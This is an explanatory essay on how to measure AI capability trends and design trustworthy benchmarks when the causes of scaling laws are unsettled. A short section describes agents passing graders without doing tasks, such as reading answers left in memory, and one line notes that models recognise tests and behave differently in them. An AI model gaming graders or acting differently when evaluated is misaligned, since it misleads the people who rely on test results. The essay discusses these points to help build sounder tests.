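# Measuring AI capability trends without a theory of why scaling works

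## What a capability trend is and what a theory of scaling would explain

A large language model is a computer program that, given some text, produces text likely to follow it. These models now write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out multi-step tasks, and newer models generally do so better than older ones. Much of the improvement came as developers used larger models, more training text and more computation, a practice known as scaling. Researchers can record quite precisely how some measures of performance change with scale, but they do not agree on why. A capability trend is a record of how the performance of the best available models changes over time. A theory of scaling would explain why performance improves with scale.

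### The stages of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often many billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these numbers by having the model repeatedly predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a formula scores how well it predicted the tokens that really came next. The training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the real text more probable. OpenAI pretrained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Scaling at this stage means using more parameters, more text or both. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

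Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with known answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Reinforcement learning is the main part of what developers call post-training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model (the scaffold, or "harness") lets the model apply it. Scaling reinforcement learning means using more practice problems, making more attempts at each and training for longer.

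A model's parameters are fixed after training, but developers can still use more computation on each answer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or make several attempts from which a checker picks one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a system that responds quickly to some questions and reasons for longer on others. Scaling at this stage increases the computation needed for every question, whereas scaling pretraining adds computation only once.

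### Loss and the scaling law

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the tokens of a text. If a model has seen "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of one half, and the next word is "chocolate", the loss on that token is 0.69. It would be 1.39 at a probability of one quarter and zero at a probability of one. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Researchers measure it on text that they kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure of progress that all developers could share.

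The best-known result about loss comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when the model size suits the budget and text is plentiful, loss follows a power law in computation:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling the computation here lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and ten times the computation lowers it by about 11%. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of computation.

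A scaling law is a function that researchers fit to test data, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Kaplan and colleagues reported numbers specific to one collection of web text, and they noted that the loss curve must flatten before it reaches zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Later versions of the law add a constant for this unavoidable loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the constant can make a fitted exponent less than half its correct value.

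To explain the scaling law rather than only fit the data, a theory should derive the exponent from something researchers can measure separately. It should predict which changes to the training text or the model would alter the exponent and where the law stops holding, and it should connect the loss to what a model can do. The formula also doesn't determine how fast models improve over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

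### Proposed explanations

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that a network represents its data as points on a smooth surface, or manifold, with d dimensions, and that extra parameters let it divide the surface into smaller cells. Halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells. If the network approximates the true function by a linear piece in each cell, the error shrinks with the square of the cell's width and the loss with its fourth power, so loss should fall as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. The prediction did well on artificial problems where the experimenters controlled d. It did worse on language models, where the observed exponent implies a d of about 53 but direct measurement gave at least 90. The theory allows loss to fall faster than the formula when the data have a simple structure, so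 it is consistent with this result but makes no precise prediction for language. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the same idea from the number of parameters to the amount of data.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats learning as the collection of separate skills. It assumes that predicting text requires many small pieces of knowledge or skill, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that models acquire the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). A model with the first n skills does badly on tokens that need one of the others, and the share of such tokens shrinks as n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as N^−α, where N is the model's parameter count. A smooth curve can therefore be the sum of many sudden steps.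 In a toy experiment with 500 puzzles, the network learned each puzzle abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the skill that a very small language model seemed to use on them. The theory required the group sizes to fall off with a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is wide enough to fit quite different theories. They also said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skills model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the skills model to cases where text is scarce. Repeated passes over the same documents add no new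 rare skills, so the benefit of a larger language model depends on how much distinct text there is.

The skills model and several of its relatives trace the power law in the loss to a power law already present in the data. To test whether the data need one, Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models to predict random walks on a randomly wired network of about 8,000 points, where no power law exists. The loss still followed a power law. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's models fix the exponents regardless of the text. On their account, the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls as C^(−1/6) when developers divide the computation well, so ten times the computation removes about a third of it. The formula fits published results from several families of models, but Liu and Gore present it as a hypothesis that needs further checking.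 Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the exponent for model size changed steadily as they replaced natural language with simpler and simpler imitations, which is in tension with this hypothesis.

The most exact test so far favours the explanation based on the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that more data lets a model detect weaker links between words further apart, and so use more of the preceding text. They measured how fast those links weaken with distance (an exponent β) and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer (an exponent γ). From these they predicted that loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent γ/(2β). The predicted exponent is 0.185 for simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and small models trained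 on each set matched the predictions without any adjustment. Liu and Gore expect an exponent of one third for any kind of data. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and Gore consider a single pass through abundant text, while Cagnetta and colleagues consider text in short supply. The experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues also covered only links across a few tens of tokens, while current commercial models take in more than 100,000 tokens at a time.

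There are serious candidate theories of why scaling works, but none is settled. In October 2026, Enoch and Dohmatob still wrote in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* that first-principles explanations "remain limited even in simple settings".

### From loss to tasks

Even a complete theory of the exponent would explain only the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. The loss can fall by the same amount because a model has got better at algebra or because it has memorized more surnames. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if someone could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text, they could forecast the scale at which models would acquire it. When OpenAI published the losses of its models, however, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. *OpenAI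 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quoted his remark. It also pointed out that the pretraining loss had hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had equal loss. Their scores on an index combining many tests still rose over time, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). How much the training stages after pretraining add depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that models fresh from pretraining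 came close to the best post-trained models on a test of knowledge, but fell far short on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

### Capability, benchmark and score

If a model's loss does not show what it can do, testers have to set it tasks. A *capability* is what a model can do on a stated kind of task when it is properly prompted and equipped and has enough attempts or computation. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, called *items*, with a fixed way of grading them. The *score* is the result under that grading rule, often the percentage of items the model got right. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, attempts and computation that testers use to get the model's best performance. Without good elicitation, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

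A *capability trend* is how the measured capability of the best available models changes over time. Its shape can depend on the test conditions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found no acceleration on one of them, an index based on the WeirdML V2 programming tasks. On these tasks, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, which may explain the difference.

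### Four questions about progress

The statement that AI is improving can answer any of four questions, and the evidence for each is different.

*Did scores rise?* This needs only the same items and the same grading on two dates.

A score can rise without any gain in ability, because the training text contained the answers or because testers got better at drawing out what a model can already do. Anyone who infers a gain in ability from a higher score has to rule out explanations like these.

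Knowing when scores rose is seldom enough to explain why. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, around the time several of its measures began to climb faster. A curve of scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

A forecaster can try to predict whether a capability will keep rising without knowing why it rises. Zhang and colleagues took open models from one period and, for each of six benchmarks, drew a curve of score against pretraining computation that only 2% of models should exceed. They then checked each curve against models from the next period. On four benchmarks, the share of models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the 2% target. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, and nothing in the earlier data had indicated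 that this benchmark would be the one to change.

OpenAI's record of its models' losses gives some idea of how much they had improved by late 2026. The losses were measured on the company's own code, so they bear most directly on coding. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses imply that the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to about 47% for that model. The losses don't measure planning, because a model can predict the next token of a program well and still fail at a task of several hundred steps.

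## What can be measured without an explanation of scaling

Researchers disagree about why scaling works, but they can still establish that a newer model does better than an older one. The case for this, the independence argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test result is an observation of behaviour. Testers gave a model certain items under certain conditions, and the model produced certain answers.
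2. Whether the result holds for further tasks of the same kind depends on how the testers chose the items, kept them secret and graded the answers.
3. None of these depends on why training worked.
4. Researchers can therefore judge a gain to be real before anyone explains it.

A gain is "real" here if the newer model would also do better on further tasks of the same kind under the same conditions.

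### The premises

The first premise is true of raw scores, but people usually want to infer more from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indications, such as the digits on a display, from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object being measured. For example, "Model B answered 350 of 500 questions correctly" is an indication, while "Model B is better at mathematics" is an outcome that rests on assumptions about the questions, the grader and the conditions.

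Benchmark scores can also depend on how the test is given. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Fourteen of the benchmarks and three of the models also appear in HELM, an earlier collection of test results. The two sets of results correlated well on ten of the shared benchmarks (0.74 on average) but poorly on the other four (0.25), where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. HELM's prompts included worked examples and the newer ones did not, which probably changed how the models formatted their answers. These correlations are rough because they are based on only three models. Testers can find and correct a fault like this by comparing prompts, without knowing why larger models score higher.

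The second premise is a matter of sampling. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a test with content validity as a sample from a universe of items that the tester cares about. The tester first defines the universe and then samples from it systematically. Suppose testers draw 500 problems at random from a large unpublished pool, and model A solves 60% of them and model B 70%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

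√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.03

The gap of ten percentage points is more than three standard errors, so luck in the choice of problems probably doesn't explain it. The formula uses only the two scores and the number of problems, so it requires no information about how either model was made.

Many benchmarks don't meet this condition, because nobody has defined the universe. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. According to a summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

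The third premise needs a qualification about secrecy. To know that a test was secret, testers have to know whether the training text contained its items or close copies of them. They can find this out without knowing why training on such text works.

If a model solves 350 of 500 unseen problems, its score and the standard error are the same whichever of the rival explanations of the scaling law is right. The choice of explanation starts to matter when someone uses that score to predict performance on kinds of task that the testers didn't sample. For example, success at algebra is weak evidence about geometry if models acquire skills one at a time, but better evidence if they improve more evenly.

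### The theory in "the same kind of task"

The most serious objection is that no measurement is free of theory. *Theory and Observation in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that anyone who uses a thermometer reading relies on claims about how thermometers work, and that the use fails if those claims are false. The encyclopedia's entry on measurement makes the stronger claim that nobody could interpret an instrument's readings without some assumptions about the quantity being measured. AI testers make such assumptions when they choose tasks, settle on a unit and decide which tasks are of the same kind. For example, grouping two problems as "reasoning tasks" assumes that reasoning is an ability and that both problems require it.

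Desai and colleagues checked groupings of this sort by sorting benchmarks by what each was meant to measure and testing whether benchmarks for the same ability ranked models more alike than benchmarks for different abilities. For reasoning and knowledge, they often did not. The researchers then predicted individual answers in two ways, assuming either one ability behind a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, assuming separate abilities improved predictions by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, the reasoning benchmarks had slightly less in common with each other than with the knowledge benchmarks.

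Answer format also had a large effect. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability, because the open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model will usually beat a very small one at both. Desai and colleagues did not correct for such a general factor, which would raise all the correlations. Even so, the results make it unsafe to judge by benchmark labels whether two tasks are of the same kind.

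The objection is correct, and it narrows the conclusion. A gain is real only for a stated kind of task, and stating the kind takes some theory of the ability being tested. To decide whether two mathematics tests cover the same kind of task, testers need to understand mathematics and how test takers go wrong, but they don't need to know the exponent of the scaling law or where it comes from.

### Construct validity

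Psychologists faced the same difficulty with attributes such as anxiety and intelligence, for which no single observation is an agreed standard. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a construct. A construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Together, these laws form a "nomological network". To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them.

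In one of their examples, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results favour anxiety. The scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although one would expect them to if the test measured ambition.

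The network can contain very little theory. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that in early research, or when the purpose is practical, a construct may only summarise which behaviours go together. Most claims about AI capabilities are of this type. Even a summary goes beyond the data, because it implies predictions about tests that nobody has run. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an investigator who finds that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities rise and fall together, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. The investigator then finds that scores on a test of copying patterns with blocks, with instructions given in mime, rise and fall with the others, and has to revise the construct even though none of the earlier scores was wrong.

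The same test can support one conclusion and not another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." BBQ is a social bias benchmark made up of questions about ambiguous social situations. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. A higher BBQ score may therefore reflect a real gain in handling ambiguous questions without being good evidence that a model is less biased.

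Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed the 1955 advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Reasoning and recall

Testers can't avoid one question about mechanism, which is whether a model recalled the answer to a problem from its training text. If it did, its success is poor evidence about how it will do on new problems. So testers apparently have to know how the model arrived at its answers to tell whether a gain is real.

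How a model arrived at one answer and why more data and computation make good answers more common are separate questions, and someone could answer either without the other. Researchers could trace every step a network takes to add two numbers and still not know why loss falls so regularly as computation increases. Cagnetta and colleagues can predict how fast loss falls as the training text grows, but they can't use their theory to tell whether a model remembered a particular answer.

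Testers can also check for recall by changing the numbers in a problem. A model that has only stored the answer should then fail, while a model that works it out should usually succeed. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar check for coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, it is a poor one. They also recommended watching how people go about a test, since frequent misreading of the questions, for example, would change what a low mathematics score means.

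Behaviour can distinguish two mechanisms only when they lead to different answers. A model that has stored a general method and applies it by rote may pass every altered version of a problem. This does not matter for a claim about capability, because the model would also solve further problems of that kind. It could matter under the stricter definition of validity that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Denny Borsboom. A test is valid in this sense only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. A tester who accepts this definition has to make claims about what happens inside a model, but not about scaling.

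### The example of the thermometer

People measured temperature usefully long before they had a good theory of it. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed how they did it in his book *Inventing Temperature*. According to NYU's lecture notes on the book's first chapter, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each thermometer maker used a private standard, so nobody could say what the degrees meant. The remedy was to mark the scale at fixed points, events such as the boiling of water that were supposed to always happen at the same temperature.

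Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 °C and a water thermometer 26 °C. An experimenter would have to know the true temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly, but could only get it from a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature ought to be. On a scale from 0 to 80, equal parts of boiling and ice-cold water should give 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and the theories of the day differed on this. John Dalton's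 implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's that they were cooler.

Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a body can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal glass read 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. Regnault needed no theory of heat for this, but he did not establish that air expands in proportion to temperature (see the NYU notes on a later chapter). Equal steps on the air thermometer's scale could therefore still have been unequal steps in temperature.

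Cronbach and Meehl, who also used the thermometer as an example, noted that the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands as it warms. People had first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and they came to trust the readings more than touch. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast describes it, researchers start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it.

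Measuring AI capability doesn't require a theory of why scaling works, just as reading a thermometer doesn't require knowing why a furnace gets hotter when it burns more coal. The theory that improved thermometers was about heat and temperature rather than how furnaces work.

AI testers can use Regnault's check by seeing whether separately built tests of one skill rank models in the same order. Agreement is weaker evidence when the tests share a fault. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones, partly because similar pressures shape which benchmarks people build. Averaging the benchmarks would not remove a distortion they share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that testers should instead apply psychologists' formal models of measurement.

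The comparison with temperature fails in some important ways. AI testing has no equivalent of boiling water, a reference point that anyone can reproduce and that always marks the same level. Mathematical ability also may not be a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult math problems, some models have beaten others on the hardest problems while solving fewer of the easier ones. The biggest difference is that AI developers see benchmark results and can train their next model on similar tasks, so a test that was sound one year can be misleading the next.

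### How much theory each claim needs

The claim that model B beats model A concerns only order. It needs a stated kind of task, a fair sample and the same grading for both models, but no unit. If testers stretched some parts of the scale and squeezed others, B would still come out ahead. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, distinguishes thermoscopes, which show only that one thing is hotter than another, from thermometers, which show by how much. Most benchmarks, like thermoscopes, show only order. Even this claim has to be about a narrower kind of task when the order depends on which problems the testers include, as it does on FrontierMath.

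Testers can compare gains in the number of correct answers directly, but to say that model B's gain in ability over model A was twice A's gain over its predecessor, they need a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of ability. Suppose the predecessor scored 60%, A 70% and B 90%. The second gain is twice the first in percentage points, but about three times the first in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which statisticians often use. The order of the models is the same on both scales, and testers can't tell from the scores which scale is right.

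Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. Psychologists have had a similar dispute for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Michell accuses test designers of assuming that mental attributes are quantities without seriously checking. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that fitting statistical models to test answers is an indirect check, because the models can fail to fit.

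The claim that progress is exponential usually requires a scale with a true zero as well as equal steps, because exponential growth means increasing by the same factor in every equal period. A temperature of 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The choice of scale also affects the shape of the curve, since taking the logarithm of each value turns an exponential curve into a straight line. Working time avoids part of this problem because it has a natural zero. It therefore makes sense to say that the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every few months, although whether the model's ability also doubles is a separate question.

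Claims about the size and shape of past gains therefore need a better theory of the ability being measured than claims about order do, but they don't need a theory of scaling, though one might help. For instance, if Michaud and colleagues are right that models learn separate skills, testers might be able to measure gains by the number of skills learned.

The independence argument does not support the claim that progress will continue, because its premises concern results that testers have already observed. Future gains depend on whether developers can obtain more data and computation, and on whether these keep producing improvements. A theory of scaling would help answer the second question, for example by predicting where the power law stops. Forecasters can extend a curve without such a theory, but they then assume that whatever produced the past gains will keep working.

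## Designing a test whose score can be trusted

Before testing any model, benchmark designers decide what ability to measure, which tasks to include, how to grade answers, whom to compare the models with, how to run the models and how to report the results. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a false gain or hide a real one. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, covers how designers handle most of these steps. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 benchmark articles from six leading conferences. The review includes no articles from after 2024 and no benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so its figures may not describe current practice.

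### Stating the ability and choosing the tasks

A definition of an ability should state which tasks require it and which don't. Otherwise people can present a gain in a narrow skill as a gain in a broad one. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. About 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the ability as a combination of smaller ones. A single score doesn't show which of these improved, and a loss in one can cancel out a gain in another.

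A test may also measure skills its designers didn't intend. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON. A model can score higher on such a test just by getting better at the format, while a capable model that makes formatting mistakes will score poorly. Designers can test formatting separately or allow retries.

The next step is to sample tasks from the full range that the definition covers. Only 17% of the benchmarks sampled any of their tasks randomly. Many designers used convenient tasks, such as questions from existing exams. For example, students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's gain on these problems may not carry over to problems with larger numbers.

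### Kinds of grader

The most common way to grade is to compare the model's answer with a stored one, which 81% of the benchmarks did for at least some items. Programs that do this rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one written differently. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs for mathematics and found that they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. The programs rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved harder problems with more complicated answers, so the scores understate real gains.

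Coding benchmarks usually rely on unit tests, small programs that check how the submitted code behaves. Tests that are too weak accept incorrect code, and tests that are too strict reject code that does what the task asked. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) audited 138 of their own Python tasks before releasing them. For 59 tasks, the reviewer could write an incorrect program that passed, and for 28, the tests required behaviour that the task description never mentioned. When the team regraded 1,890 stored programs with the corrected tests, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but correcting the tests nearly doubled the gap between the best and worst models, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

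Even well-established tests miss errors. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found that the official tests on AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted 589 faulty programs that people had submitted, across 74 of 106 problems. To estimate how much their own tests miss, Siddeeq and colleagues inserted about 4,000 small faults into correct solutions. The full set of tests caught 83% of them, and the hidden tests that determine the score caught 75%. Adding tests can make a grader too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), one team strengthened the tests for 500 software repair tasks and found that on 53 of them the new tests depended on incidental details of how the reference solution worked.

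A formal proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it may not be the theorem the designers intended. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are used in optics. Its assumptions contradicted each other, so anything followed from them and a valid proof established nothing. The researchers now check for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still goes through, it never depended on the conclusion. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. *ProofVMM* (2026) points out that Lean's functions return default values where mathematicians would leave the result undefined, so the greatest lower bound of an empty set is 0.

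Human judges can grade work that has no single correct answer, but they disagree. When two of Bean's expert reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If testers use more lenient judges for a newer model, its score can rise without any gain in ability.

A language model can also act as the judge, and it recognises equivalent answers better than fixed rules do. On one set of mathematics problems, adding model judges raised the share of correct answers recognised from 84% to 92%. However, Huang and colleagues showed that wrong answers containing empty characters or garbled text could fool judges that wrote out their reasoning. Those judges were small models, but larger ones make mistakes too. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 gave credit for partially correct answers.

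### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader gives wrong results if the question or the stored answer is faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) quotes a GSM8K problem with ten stalls of cows in one sentence and twenty stalls in the next, so the problem has no correct answer.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the apparent errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 errors, they attributed 194 to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% after they removed faulty questions. Anyone who compared the uncorrected score with the corrected one would see a gain of more than 30 points from the same model.

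The corrected score is probably somewhat too high. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and they removed the faulty ones. Questions where the model's answer matched a wrong key would have stayed in. On the other two benchmarks, they repaired questions where they could, and scores still rose steeply. The published score on one of these, CritPt, was 32%. With the same questions but new answer keys and a different grading procedure, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on the 56 of 70 problems that the physicists had the expertise to check.

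Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with questions where many models give the same answer and it doesn't match the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used this method on cybersecurity benchmarks. Of about 1,000 flagged questions, the key was wrong in 24% and right in 65%, so agreement among models is a reason to check a key but not to change it. Mistakes also spread when designers reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K in several later benchmarks.

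### Passing without doing the task

Sometimes a model can satisfy the grader without doing the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts the task as done if the agent changes nothing. A program that always returned an empty response therefore scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. Another benchmark, KernelBench, left the correct results in memory, where the submitted code could read them.

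Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity, which means a model can complete the task only if it has the ability in question, from outcome validity, which means the grader passes an attempt only if the model completed the task. Designers can test for both by running a program that does nothing and a reference solution that should always pass. They can also keep the answers out of the model's reach. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent calculates the scores on hidden data, and another checks the record of each attempt for cheating.

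### The human baseline

A score of 60% means little to most readers unless they know how well people do on the same items. About 32% of the benchmarks in Bean's review included a human baseline. Testing people also helps find faulty items, because when an expert gets an easy question wrong, the question itself may contain a mistake.

A comparison between a model and humans depends on which people take the test. A model can appear to reach expert level because the participants were not experts, had too little time or lacked tools that the model had. If designers later recruit a weaker group, the model may overtake "humans" without having improved. The number of attempts also matters, because a model can start afresh on each attempt, whereas a person remembers the previous one. Testers should therefore not compare a model's best result in four attempts with a person's only attempt.

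### Running the models

The prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the limit on computation can change a score as much as a new model does. Two open models that Ansari and colleagues tested on the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam show the effect of attempts:

| Model | Average over four attempts | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51% | 78% |
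| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% |

Switching to the more generous rule adds 27 points to GLM-5.3-Flash's score, more than the 22-point gap between the two models under the stricter rule. Both numbers are useful, because the average shows how reliable a model is on a single attempt, while the other column shows what it can do if someone can recognise the correct answer among several.

Differences in tools and computation can make comparisons between models hard to interpret. On the corrected CritPt problems, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 88% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55%, but GPT-5.6-Sol had tools and ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while Gemini had no tools and ran at a lower setting. The gap doesn't show how much better GPT-5.6-Sol would be under equal conditions. A low token limit can also cut a model off before it answers, which looks like a lack of ability.

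Some changes make little difference. Siddeeq and colleagues added an instruction to prioritise security and found no significant change in how often any of seven models produced correct code. Testers usually can't know in advance which changes will matter, so a fair comparison over time should hold the following fixed:

- the items, the answer key and the version of the grader
- the prompt, including any worked examples
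- the tools and the scaffold
- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them
- the limit on tokens, time or cost

A set-up designed for an older model may not show everything a newer one can do, so fixed conditions can hide a real gain. If testers instead give each model its best set-up, some of the rise in scores may come from better tools. Testers can separate the two effects by rerunning the older model with the new set-up. Any improvement in the older model's score comes from the set-up, and the remaining gap between the models is the gain from the new model under those conditions. This isn't always possible, because developers withdraw old models and can change a model without changing its name. If testers store every answer, they can at least regrade old results when they correct the answer key.

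Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

### Sampling error

Even on a well-made test, a score depends partly on which items the designers happened to choose. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 70% on 500 items, this is

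1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.040

or about 4 points, so the interval runs from 66% to 74%. For a score of 80% on 30 competition problems, it is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.143

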